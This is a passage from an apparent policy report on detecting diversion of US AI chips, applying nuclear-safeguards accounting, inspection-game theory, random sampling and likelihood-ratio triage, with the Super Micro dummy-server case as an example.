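Inspectors cannot tell one portion of the plutonium in a tank from another, so they can only compare totals. But each chip has its own serial number and secret key, so an agency can ask what happened to each silent chip.

On the bad day, 120 chips are silent, of which 20 have been diverted. If 85% of the 100 lawful chips reply within a month, as in the earlier illustration, 15 would still be silent. If owners can document that 10 of those were scrapped or returned to the maker, 25 silent chips remain unexplained, five lawful and 20 diverted. The inspector then has a list of 25 serial numbers instead of a slightly high total, and the diverted share of the chips in question has risen from 17% to 80%.

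Clustered failures do less damage to this list, because most of the chips in an outage come back together.

A registry can present the result as a balance like those used in nuclear material accounting. Suppose a site began the year with 9,800 chips, received 400 and has documents for 200 that left. It should have 10,000. If 9,975 have replied or been seen by an inspector in the past month, 25 are unaccounted for. At sites that handle only countable items, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero and treats any other result as a problem to investigate. Chip owners can't meet that standard every day, but over a few months they should come close.

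A nuclear plant's operator can use false records of discards and transfers to waste to bring its material unaccounted for (MUF) to any figure it wants, so the IAEA has to verify that these records are genuine. Scrap certificates need checking too, because a false one can make a missing chip appear accounted for in a registry.

### Why inspections must be unpredictable

The calculations so far treat missing chips like defects in a factory. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection from quality control because a defective part doesn't try to avoid the inspector. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, make a similar point about nuclear material accounts, which the inspected party may have manipulated. They and others use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else will do.

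*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers don't pay if inspectors never check. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays, but the checks cost more than they bring in, so inspectors have a reason to stop, and passengers then stop paying again. No fixed choice is stable, so the inspector has to check at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is one passenger in 20. A passenger who dodges the fare then pays as much on average as one who buys a ticket.

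In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of the fare checks, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half. Since the city was checking about as often as the model recommends, Avenhaus suspects that the checks weren't truly random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

A second model concerns arms control, where the aim is for nobody to break the rules. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected party to behave legally. Avenhaus shows that this requires

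detection probability > gain / (gain + penalty)

where the gain is what a violator makes if undetected, and the penalty is what it loses if caught. At the 64% detection probability of the independent example, a penalty of about 0.6 times the gain is enough to deter. At 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. Clustered faults therefore weaken deterrence as well as detection, and a shell company that expects to dissolve before anyone can fine it may not be deterred at either level.

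If everybody obeys the rules, every alarm is false, so an inspector who is free to choose will be tempted to stop inspecting. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector commits publicly to a test whose false-alarm rate is just high enough to make obeying the better choice. For BIS, this would mean announcing how many random checks it will make each year and keeping secret which chips it will check. The commitment would matter most after several quiet years, when the checks would look like a waste of money. BIS should also limit the burden of false alarms on lawful owners, since in the model that burden makes obeying the rules less attractive.

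Inspection dates have to be unpredictable too. If BIS visits each site once a year, an owner knows after the visit that no inspector will come for months. A site that has just passed should still have a chance of another visit the next week. The IAEA makes some inspections at short notice on random dates. At nuclear fuel factories, operators file their operating data almost in real time, before they know whether an inspector is coming, so they can't adjust the figures once they find out. Chip owners could file their daily lists of absent chips in the same way.

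An authority can also detect violations in the same average time with many quick inspections as with a few thorough ones. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, calculate how long a violation is likely to last, given the number of inspections and the chance that each one misses it. For chips, the quick inspections could be remote checks.

According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, an inspector monitoring two parties should concentrate on one, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort adds more to detection than the last. If each extra unit adds less, the inspector should divide the effort between both. A site visit resembles the first case, because travelling to the site detects nothing until the inspector starts checking chips. Remote checks resemble the second. BIS could therefore spread remote checks across all sites and choose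 which ones to visit at random.

### Random checks, including of chips that raise no alert

The IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check when some may be missing:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number missing, and β is the chance of missing all of them. For a site with 10,000 chips, it gives these sample sizes:

| Chance of finding at least one missing chip | Checks needed if 20 are missing | Checks needed if 200 are missing |
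|---|---|---|
| 20% | 111 | 12 |
| 50% | 341 | 35 |
| 90% | 1,088 | 115 |

These figures don't depend on how often lawful chips go silent, because the inspector looks for the chip itself. They assume the inspector can recognize a fake. If all 20 missing chips are among the 120 silent ones, 14 random checks from the silent list give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

But checking only silent chips can't show how many diverted chips still respond. In the earlier illustration, 12,000 of the 60,000 diverted chips raised no alert. BIS could estimate that number by inspecting a random sample of chips that look normal. In a fleet of 3 million, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four of the 12,000. If inspectors found four, BIS would estimate 12,000 missed diversions, with a 95% range of roughly 3,300 to 31,000. If they found none, BIS could be 95% confident that it had missed no more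 than about 9,000.

The sample has to come from many sites. Smugglers move chips in batches, so checking 50 chips at each of 20 sites reveals much less than checking 1,000 chips drawn separately from the whole registry. Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests would make drawing from the whole registry practical. Owners would send the chosen chips to an embassy and, the two suggest, borrow substitutes in the meantime. A thousand requests a year would be few compared with the 13,500 replacements expected in a fleet of that size. Because embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

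BIS could sample risky resellers more heavily, and Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violators stand to gain the most. BIS would then have to weight the results so that a high rate among risky resellers didn't inflate the estimate for everyone else. Every chip, including those of the large cloud companies, must have some chance of selection.

A returned chip shows that the owner could produce it, but not who had been using it. To find chips that serve a prohibited user without moving, auditors would also need to examine the customer records for the sampled chips. Sampling from the registry also misses any chip that isn't in it. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where inspections of declared sites failed to reveal a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Afterwards it began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. For chips,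 that would mean comparing the registry with production, sales and customs data.

The Chip Security Act requires neither random audits nor a record of each chip's location and user. Rehman argues for both, and the random audits depend on the record because BIS needs a list of chips to sample from.

### Whether small leaks matter

Twenty chips fill two and a half servers, and a few dozen used by a university may add little to China's computing power. An agency with few investigators could reasonably look only for large smuggling rings. Even the IAEA sets its goals by significant quantities and doesn't try to detect the loss of every gram.

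A bomb needs a rough minimum amount of plutonium, but computing power has no such threshold, and a buyer can assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. If 100 sites each lose 20 chips, 2,000 are missing, though each site may look normal. *Recursive inspection games* models violations that add up in this way, such as a series of thefts in which the last one completes the material for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which an inspector usually won't know.

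Combining the sites' counts also makes the loss easier to detect. If faults at different sites are independent, the standard deviation for 100 sites is only 10 times that for one. Even in the clustered example, it rises only from 60 to 600, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the 2,000 missing chips about 95% of the time, compared with 10% for 20 chips at a single site. A firmware bug affecting all the sites, or the same small error in every site's normal rate, would make this test unreliable.

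The combined count can't show which chips are missing or whether they went to the same place. To find out, BIS would have to go back to the serial numbers and look for a common buyer or reseller.

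## Deciding which alerts to investigate

BIS can infer from a high count of silent chips that something is wrong, but investigators have to start with a particular site, buyer or reseller. Triage means ranking alerts so that a small staff investigates the most valuable ones first.

### From alert to case

Suppose 840 chips at a data center near Kuala Lumpur stop replying one Monday. The companies and BIS could handle the alerts in six steps.

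1. Merge alerts that probably share a cause. The chips went silent within a minute of each other, so the system opens one incident instead of 840.
2. Repeat the check. By Wednesday, 640 chips have replied from the right place. The other 200, which fill 25 servers, have not.
3. Match the rest against notices and repair records. Nobody has filed a notice for the 200 serial numbers, and the chipmaker has not received them for repair.
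4. Score the incident, using what BIS knows about the buyer and the chips' route.
5. Assign a follow-up, such as a call, a video inspection or a visit.
6. Record the result and the evidence behind it.

Software can do most of the first three steps, which leaves staff time for the remaining incidents. A few incidents should not wait for a repeat check. For example, if the buyer in an incident is expecting another delivery, BIS can stop it only if somebody looks at the incident before the delivery arrives.

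Companies are better placed to do the early steps. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* draws on interviews with officials and companies about tracking technology in exports such as machine tools. Most current and former officials thought that licensing agencies lacked the time and technical skill to analyze large amounts of device data. Interviewees in both government and industry preferred that the manufacturer analyze the data and report anomalies, and that the government decide how to respond. However, BIS would have to do the scoring, because companies can't see its license records or one another's customers. If companies reported everything to protect themselves, BIS would also have to repeat the first three steps.

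### A score from likelihood ratios

A score can combine clues in the same way as the earlier calculations for silence, by multiplying the odds of diversion by each clue's likelihood ratio. The starting odds come from similar past incidents. Suppose one in 51 past incidents that reached the fourth step turned out to be a diversion, which gives odds of 1 to 50. (All figures in this example are invented.) The chips in those incidents had also stayed silent, so the starting odds already include the silence, and multiplying by its likelihood ratio would count it twice.

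| Clue | Diversions with this clue | Lawful incidents with this clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:50 | 2% |
| Buyer history: company is under a year old | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4:50 | 7% |
| Reseller chain: reseller's other customers have unexplained silent chips | 30% | 10% | 3 | 12:50 | 19% |
| Shipment data: buyer's freight company sent servers to Hong Kong that week | 10% | 2% | 5 | 60:50 | 55% |
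| Number of chips: 200, in whole servers | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 90:50 | 64% |

The number of chips hardly changes the probability, because outages also silence whole servers. It matters much more for the value of the case.

Reassuring facts have to lower the score, which can't happen in a system that only adds points for warning signs. In the table, 60% of diversions and 90% of lawful incidents involve a buyer that is at least a year old, so an established buyer has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or 0.67. If the buyer were established instead of new, the final chance of diversion would be 23%, not 64%.

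As with chips that share a network switch, multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer unless the clues are independent, both among diversions and among lawful incidents. Suppose the young company's address is a rented desk in a shared office. This clue appears in 36% of diversions and 9% of lawful incidents, so its ratio is also 4, and multiplying by it would raise the chance of diversion from 64% to 88%. But young companies often rent desks. If the two clues appear together in 32% of diversions and 8% of lawful incidents, the pair has a ratio of 4, the same as the company's age alone, and the chance of diversion is still 64%. With a third clue of the same kind, such as the lack of a website, multiplying would wrongly give 97%.

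The best remedy is to measure how often clues occur together. Until BIS has enough cases for that, it could sort clues into groups, such as one for all clues that suggest a shell company, and count only the strongest clue in each group.

Even without double counting, the score is only as accurate as the ratios. If the true ratios are all half as large as the four in the table, the chance of diversion is 10%. BIS should therefore use the score at first to rank cases, and treat it as a probability only after enough recorded results have confirmed it.

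### Who holds the data

Tech Policy Press objects to chip tracking partly because a chip's location means little if you don't know who uses the chip. That is a good reason to combine location alerts with other records, which several parties hold.

| Data | Who holds it | What it can reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export filings | BIS, the Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection | Shipments leaving the United States | Later shipments between other countries |
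| License records | BIS | Approved quantities and end users | What is at the site now |
| Foreign customs data | Foreign governments, some private data companies | Onward shipments | Goods under a false description |
| Corporate ownership | National registers, private databases | A company's age, address and owners | Owners who hide behind others |
| Red flags in a sale | Exporters and resellers | Orders that don't fit the buyer | Sellers who ignore or conceal them |

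Exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, and the government keeps the filings confidential, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. In its guidance on red flags, BIS tells exporters to watch for orders that don't match a buyer's stated needs, or equipment that wouldn't suit the declared location. There are also specific red flags for resellers and distributors, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stricter checks on these middlemen.

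Criminal cases offer examples of such clues. In a Texas case, conspirators allegedly described GPUs as "adapters" on shipping documents and gave vacant office suites as business addresses, according to Click2Houston (2025). In Florida, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake realty company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. They told the court that 400 A100s had made the journey, Fortune (2026) reports. In a third case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that three people named Thai companies as buyers of servers meant for China. A seller could have asked why a realty company needed hundreds of AI chips, but someone searching customs records for GPUs could miss a shipment described as "adapters".

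### What trade data can reveal

*Covert Compute*, the September 2026 report from C4ADS, a research group in Washington, describes 50 diverted shipments that Kondi identified. They went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth an average of about $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight chips. Outsiders can therefore use trade data to find diversions far too small to show up in a country's totals.

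In just six months of government records, Kondi found the 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. Sellers had bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars, and the deals went through companies without the usual credentials. She counted only chips named in the documents, so her figures almost certainly understate the total.

A match in trade data is therefore strong evidence of diversion, but the lack of one is only very weak evidence against it. Suppose customs records list the chips in 5% of diversions, and a misleading match appears in 0.1% of lawful incidents. A match then multiplies the odds of diversion by 50, while finding no match lowers them by only about 5%.

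Trade records can also provide names to search for in the chip registry. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. It also traced a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had also exported similar hardware. If it appeared as a reseller in several otherwise unrelated alerts, BIS would have good reason to treat them as one case.

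National totals are less helpful for choosing between alerts. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out a gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the same server trade. Both findings suggest that Malaysia deserves attention, but investigators can't use either to tell a smuggler there from an honest data center.

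Ownership records can raise suspicions that a location check would not. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Chinese ownership gives BIS a reason to ask who uses the chips, though it doesn't prove that anyone in China does.

US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). They have not published how many of those shipments went to China, so outsiders can't judge how well they chose which shipments to track.

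The usual measure of targeting is the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation. It should be compared with the hit rate of random inspections. If BIS visited 100 high-scoring sites and found diversion at 20, the score would be excellent compared with a random hit rate of 1%, but useless compared with one of 20%. Indictments can't provide a hit rate because they leave out the inspections that found nothing.

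### When a case is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an incident is a diversion, V the value of catching it, and C the cost of investigating. BIS pays C whether or not it finds anything, so the average gain is p × V − C. An investigation is worthwhile when

p × V > C, or p > C / V

V is hard to estimate. Chips that have reached China rarely come back, so most of V comes from stopping the next delivery and exposing the people involved. Suppose BIS values a catch at $2,000 per chip, and an investigation takes 10 days of staff time at $1,000 a day. For the 200 chips near Kuala Lumpur, V is $400,000 and C is $10,000, so any chance of diversion above 2.5% justifies investigating.

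This leaves out the burden on innocent owners. If an investigation costs a lawful owner H, the rule becomes

p × V > C + (1 − p) × H

With H at $10,000, the minimum chance of diversion for the same incident rises to about 5%, still far below the example's 64%.

The rule also assumes that BIS can hire another investigator whenever a case is worth the money. In practice, BIS has a fixed number of investigators, and time spent on one case is unavailable for others, so it should rank cases by expected value per day of work. Suppose four incidents are waiting and investigators have 20 days.

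| Incident | Chips | Chance of diversion | Expected value (p × V) | Days needed | Expected value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 64% | $256,000 | 10 | $25,600 |
| B | 600 | 15% | $180,000 | 10 | $18,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 8% | $320,000 | 20 | $16,000 |
| D | 50 | 80% | $80,000 | 10 | $8,000 |

All four incidents pass the simple test, because each is worth much more than $1,000 a day. If an office starts with the highest value per day, it will investigate A and B, worth a total of $436,000. If it starts with the most likely diversions, it will investigate D and A, worth $336,000. If it starts with the largest expected value, it will spend all 20 days on C, worth $320,000.

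During the shortage, another 10-day case has to be worth more than $180,000 to displace B. For a case with 200 chips, that requires a chance of diversion above 45%, compared with 2.5% when staff were plentiful. The cutoff should therefore change with the workload, because a fixed rule such as "investigate everything above 10%" would create a backlog in a busy month and leave staff idle in a quiet one.

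Strict ranking would also encourage smugglers to keep each theft small. BIS would never reach a case with two missing servers, so a careful smuggler would take two at a time from many sites. If BIS grouped incidents by reseller as well as by site, some of these thefts would add up to a case worth investigating. BIS would have to rely on random audits for the rest.

### Choosing a follow-up

BIS can often learn enough from a much cheaper step than a full investigation. The table compares four options. The effectiveness ratings come from Avellar and Grunewald, with their rating for tracing chips through export documents used as a proxy for the rating of the owner's explanation. The costs are judgments, as are all the speeds except the 24 to 48 hours for a return.

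| Follow-up | Cost to BIS | Speed | Effectiveness | How a smuggler could beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's explanation, with records | Very low | Days | Low | Forged documents |
| Live video, directed by an inspector | Low | Days | Medium | A staged room or AI-generated video |
| Short-notice return of a chip | Moderate | 24 to 48 hours to ship it | High | A replica, or a real chip hurried back |
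| Site visit | High | Weeks | High | Replica servers and false staff |

Experts disagree about returns. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says CSET found both mail-in and video inspections not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald would address some of the risks by training embassy staff to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. They would also require owners to use an established shipping company, to make it harder to send a chip from the wrong place. The short deadline is also meant to show that the chip was already in the country.

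CSET's doubts seem justified for a single chip. The flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could carry one chip back in time to mail it. Doing the same for 20 chips chosen at random would be much harder, especially if they were in 20 different servers. Returns are therefore better evidence when BIS asks for several chips at once.

Video can also be faked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, and that the camera sign its footage with the time and place. If staff also power up some of the missing chips and the chips prove their identities, a smuggler would need the real hardware as well as a staged room. The room could still be in another country, so the inspector should time the chips' replies from a nearby landmark server during the call.

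Checks that take little effort should usually come first. An email to the owner may settle an incident with a 5% chance of diversion, and a false answer does little harm because BIS can still send someone later. But asking also warns a smuggler, so for the 200 chips near Kuala Lumpur, BIS would do better to ask the supplier to hold the next delivery, then visit at short notice without telling the owner which serial numbers it wants to see.

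### The Super Micro servers

The 2026 Super Micro case shows how even a site visit could wrongly clear an alert. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say many of the servers went to China in unmarked boxes, and that the defendants set up thousands of replicas, or "dummies", in the company's warehouses.

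The manufacturer carried out an audit in August 2025. The broadcaster KION reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", allegedly took photos and videos of the dummies for one of the auditors, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that the Southeast Asian company had paid for. The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

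Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The four counts included conspiring to violate export controls and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

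The Justice Department does not say whether the dummies fooled the Commerce inspectors. But the risk that they did is large enough that BIS should account for it when scoring a clean visit. Suppose inspectors who only look at servers and read their stickers approve 95% of lawful sites and 30% of sites that have diverted their chips. A clean visit then has a likelihood ratio of 30/95, or about 0.32. For the incident near Kuala Lumpur, that would lower the chance of diversion from 64% to 36%, which is still far too high to close the case. If the inspectors also made a random sample of chips prove their identities, and only 2% of diverted sites could pass, a clean visit would lower the chance from 64% to about 4%.

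A visit is also worth less if it might miss a diversion. If visits find only 70% of diversions, BIS should multiply p × V by 0.7 before comparing the result with the cost.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that the company should send inspectors the names and credentials of its representatives in advance, and that inspectors should check them on arrival. Inspectors should also test whether the equipment works and look for signs that somebody has moved the stickers.

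The alleged scheme also produced false reassurance before any inspector arrived. As the company's purchases grew, the manufacturer's compliance team stopped some shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the company would appear to have enough data-center space. Counting the lifted holds, the audit and the leases as three separate reasons for trust in a risk score would have been the same mistake as counting a shell company three times, because the same people were allegedly responsible for all of them.

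BIS should therefore give more weight to evidence that the buyer and its associates could not have produced. An assurance from an employee of a well-known supplier may not qualify, because the employee could be working with the buyer. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026)). A power company's bills would be better evidence of whether thousands of servers were running in a warehouse.

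### Objections to scoring

Honest buyers in Malaysia may reasonably object to a score that counts their country against them. Suppose 2% of Malaysian incidents are diversions, compared with 0.4% elsewhere. The country is then a useful clue, but 98% of Malaysian incidents are still innocent, and the owners of those chips would face more questions than owners elsewhere whose chips had identical faults.

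BIS could limit this burden by using the country only to choose between follow-ups that take little effort, and dropping it once better evidence is available. Dropping it also makes the score more accurate, because country overlaps heavily with reseller and shipping route, so including all three would count some of the same evidence twice. Relying on country would also leave an obvious gap for smugglers, since the alleged front companies in the Florida and Texas cases had American addresses.

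Past investigations can also bias the score. Suppose two groups of buyers have the same 2% rate of diversion, but BIS makes 900 visits to the first and 100 to the second. It will find about 18 diversions in the first group and two in the second. If the score uses the number of past cases, the first group will look nine times as risky and attract even more visits. Using the number of diversions found per visit avoids this error, provided BIS also makes some random visits to both groups.

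Hits per visit can still be misleading if some smugglers fool the inspectors. If BIS records a site full of dummy servers as lawful, the score will understate the risk from similar buyers. BIS should therefore record how it cleared each case, so that analysts can give less weight to clearances based on paperwork or a quick look.

Owners will also find it hard to contest a secret score, because they can't correct a mistake they don't know about, such as a registry entry that links them to the wrong reseller. BIS still has a fair reason for secrecy, because a smuggler who knew that companies under a year old scored badly could buy an older one.

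BIS could publish the kinds of evidence that go into a score but keep their weights secret. Before taking any action that hurts an owner, it could tell the owner the facts it relied on, unless that would expose an active investigation. An official who had no part in the case could review complaints. A high score should justify only a closer look, and BIS should need evidence from that follow-up before it penalizes anyone. These safeguards would not satisfy every critic, since a short-notice visit is itself a burden. But without a score, investigators would rely on their private judgment, which can carry the same biases and is harder to test.

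Some clues remain useful even when everyone knows about them. A smuggler can buy an old company in a week but can't easily produce three years of fast, signed replies from the right place.

### What a program should publish

A chip-tracking program could publish these measures every six months without revealing its weights or naming any site:

- the number of alerts and the number of incidents, with the number of distinct chips involved;
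- the share of incidents with each cause, including "unknown";
- the share of incidents in each score range that turned out to be diversions, which would show whether a 60% score really means 60%;
- the hit rate of visits chosen by score, next to the hit rate of random visits;
- the share of cleared cases that later proved to be diversions, separately for explanations, video, returned chips and site visits;
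- the false-alarm rate by country and by size of owner;
- the time from alert to decision, and the number of incidents still waiting;
- the number of complaints from owners, and how often BIS changed its decision.

BIS would have to recheck some cleared cases. It could choose a small random sample each year and send different inspectors, without notifying the people who originally cleared those cases.
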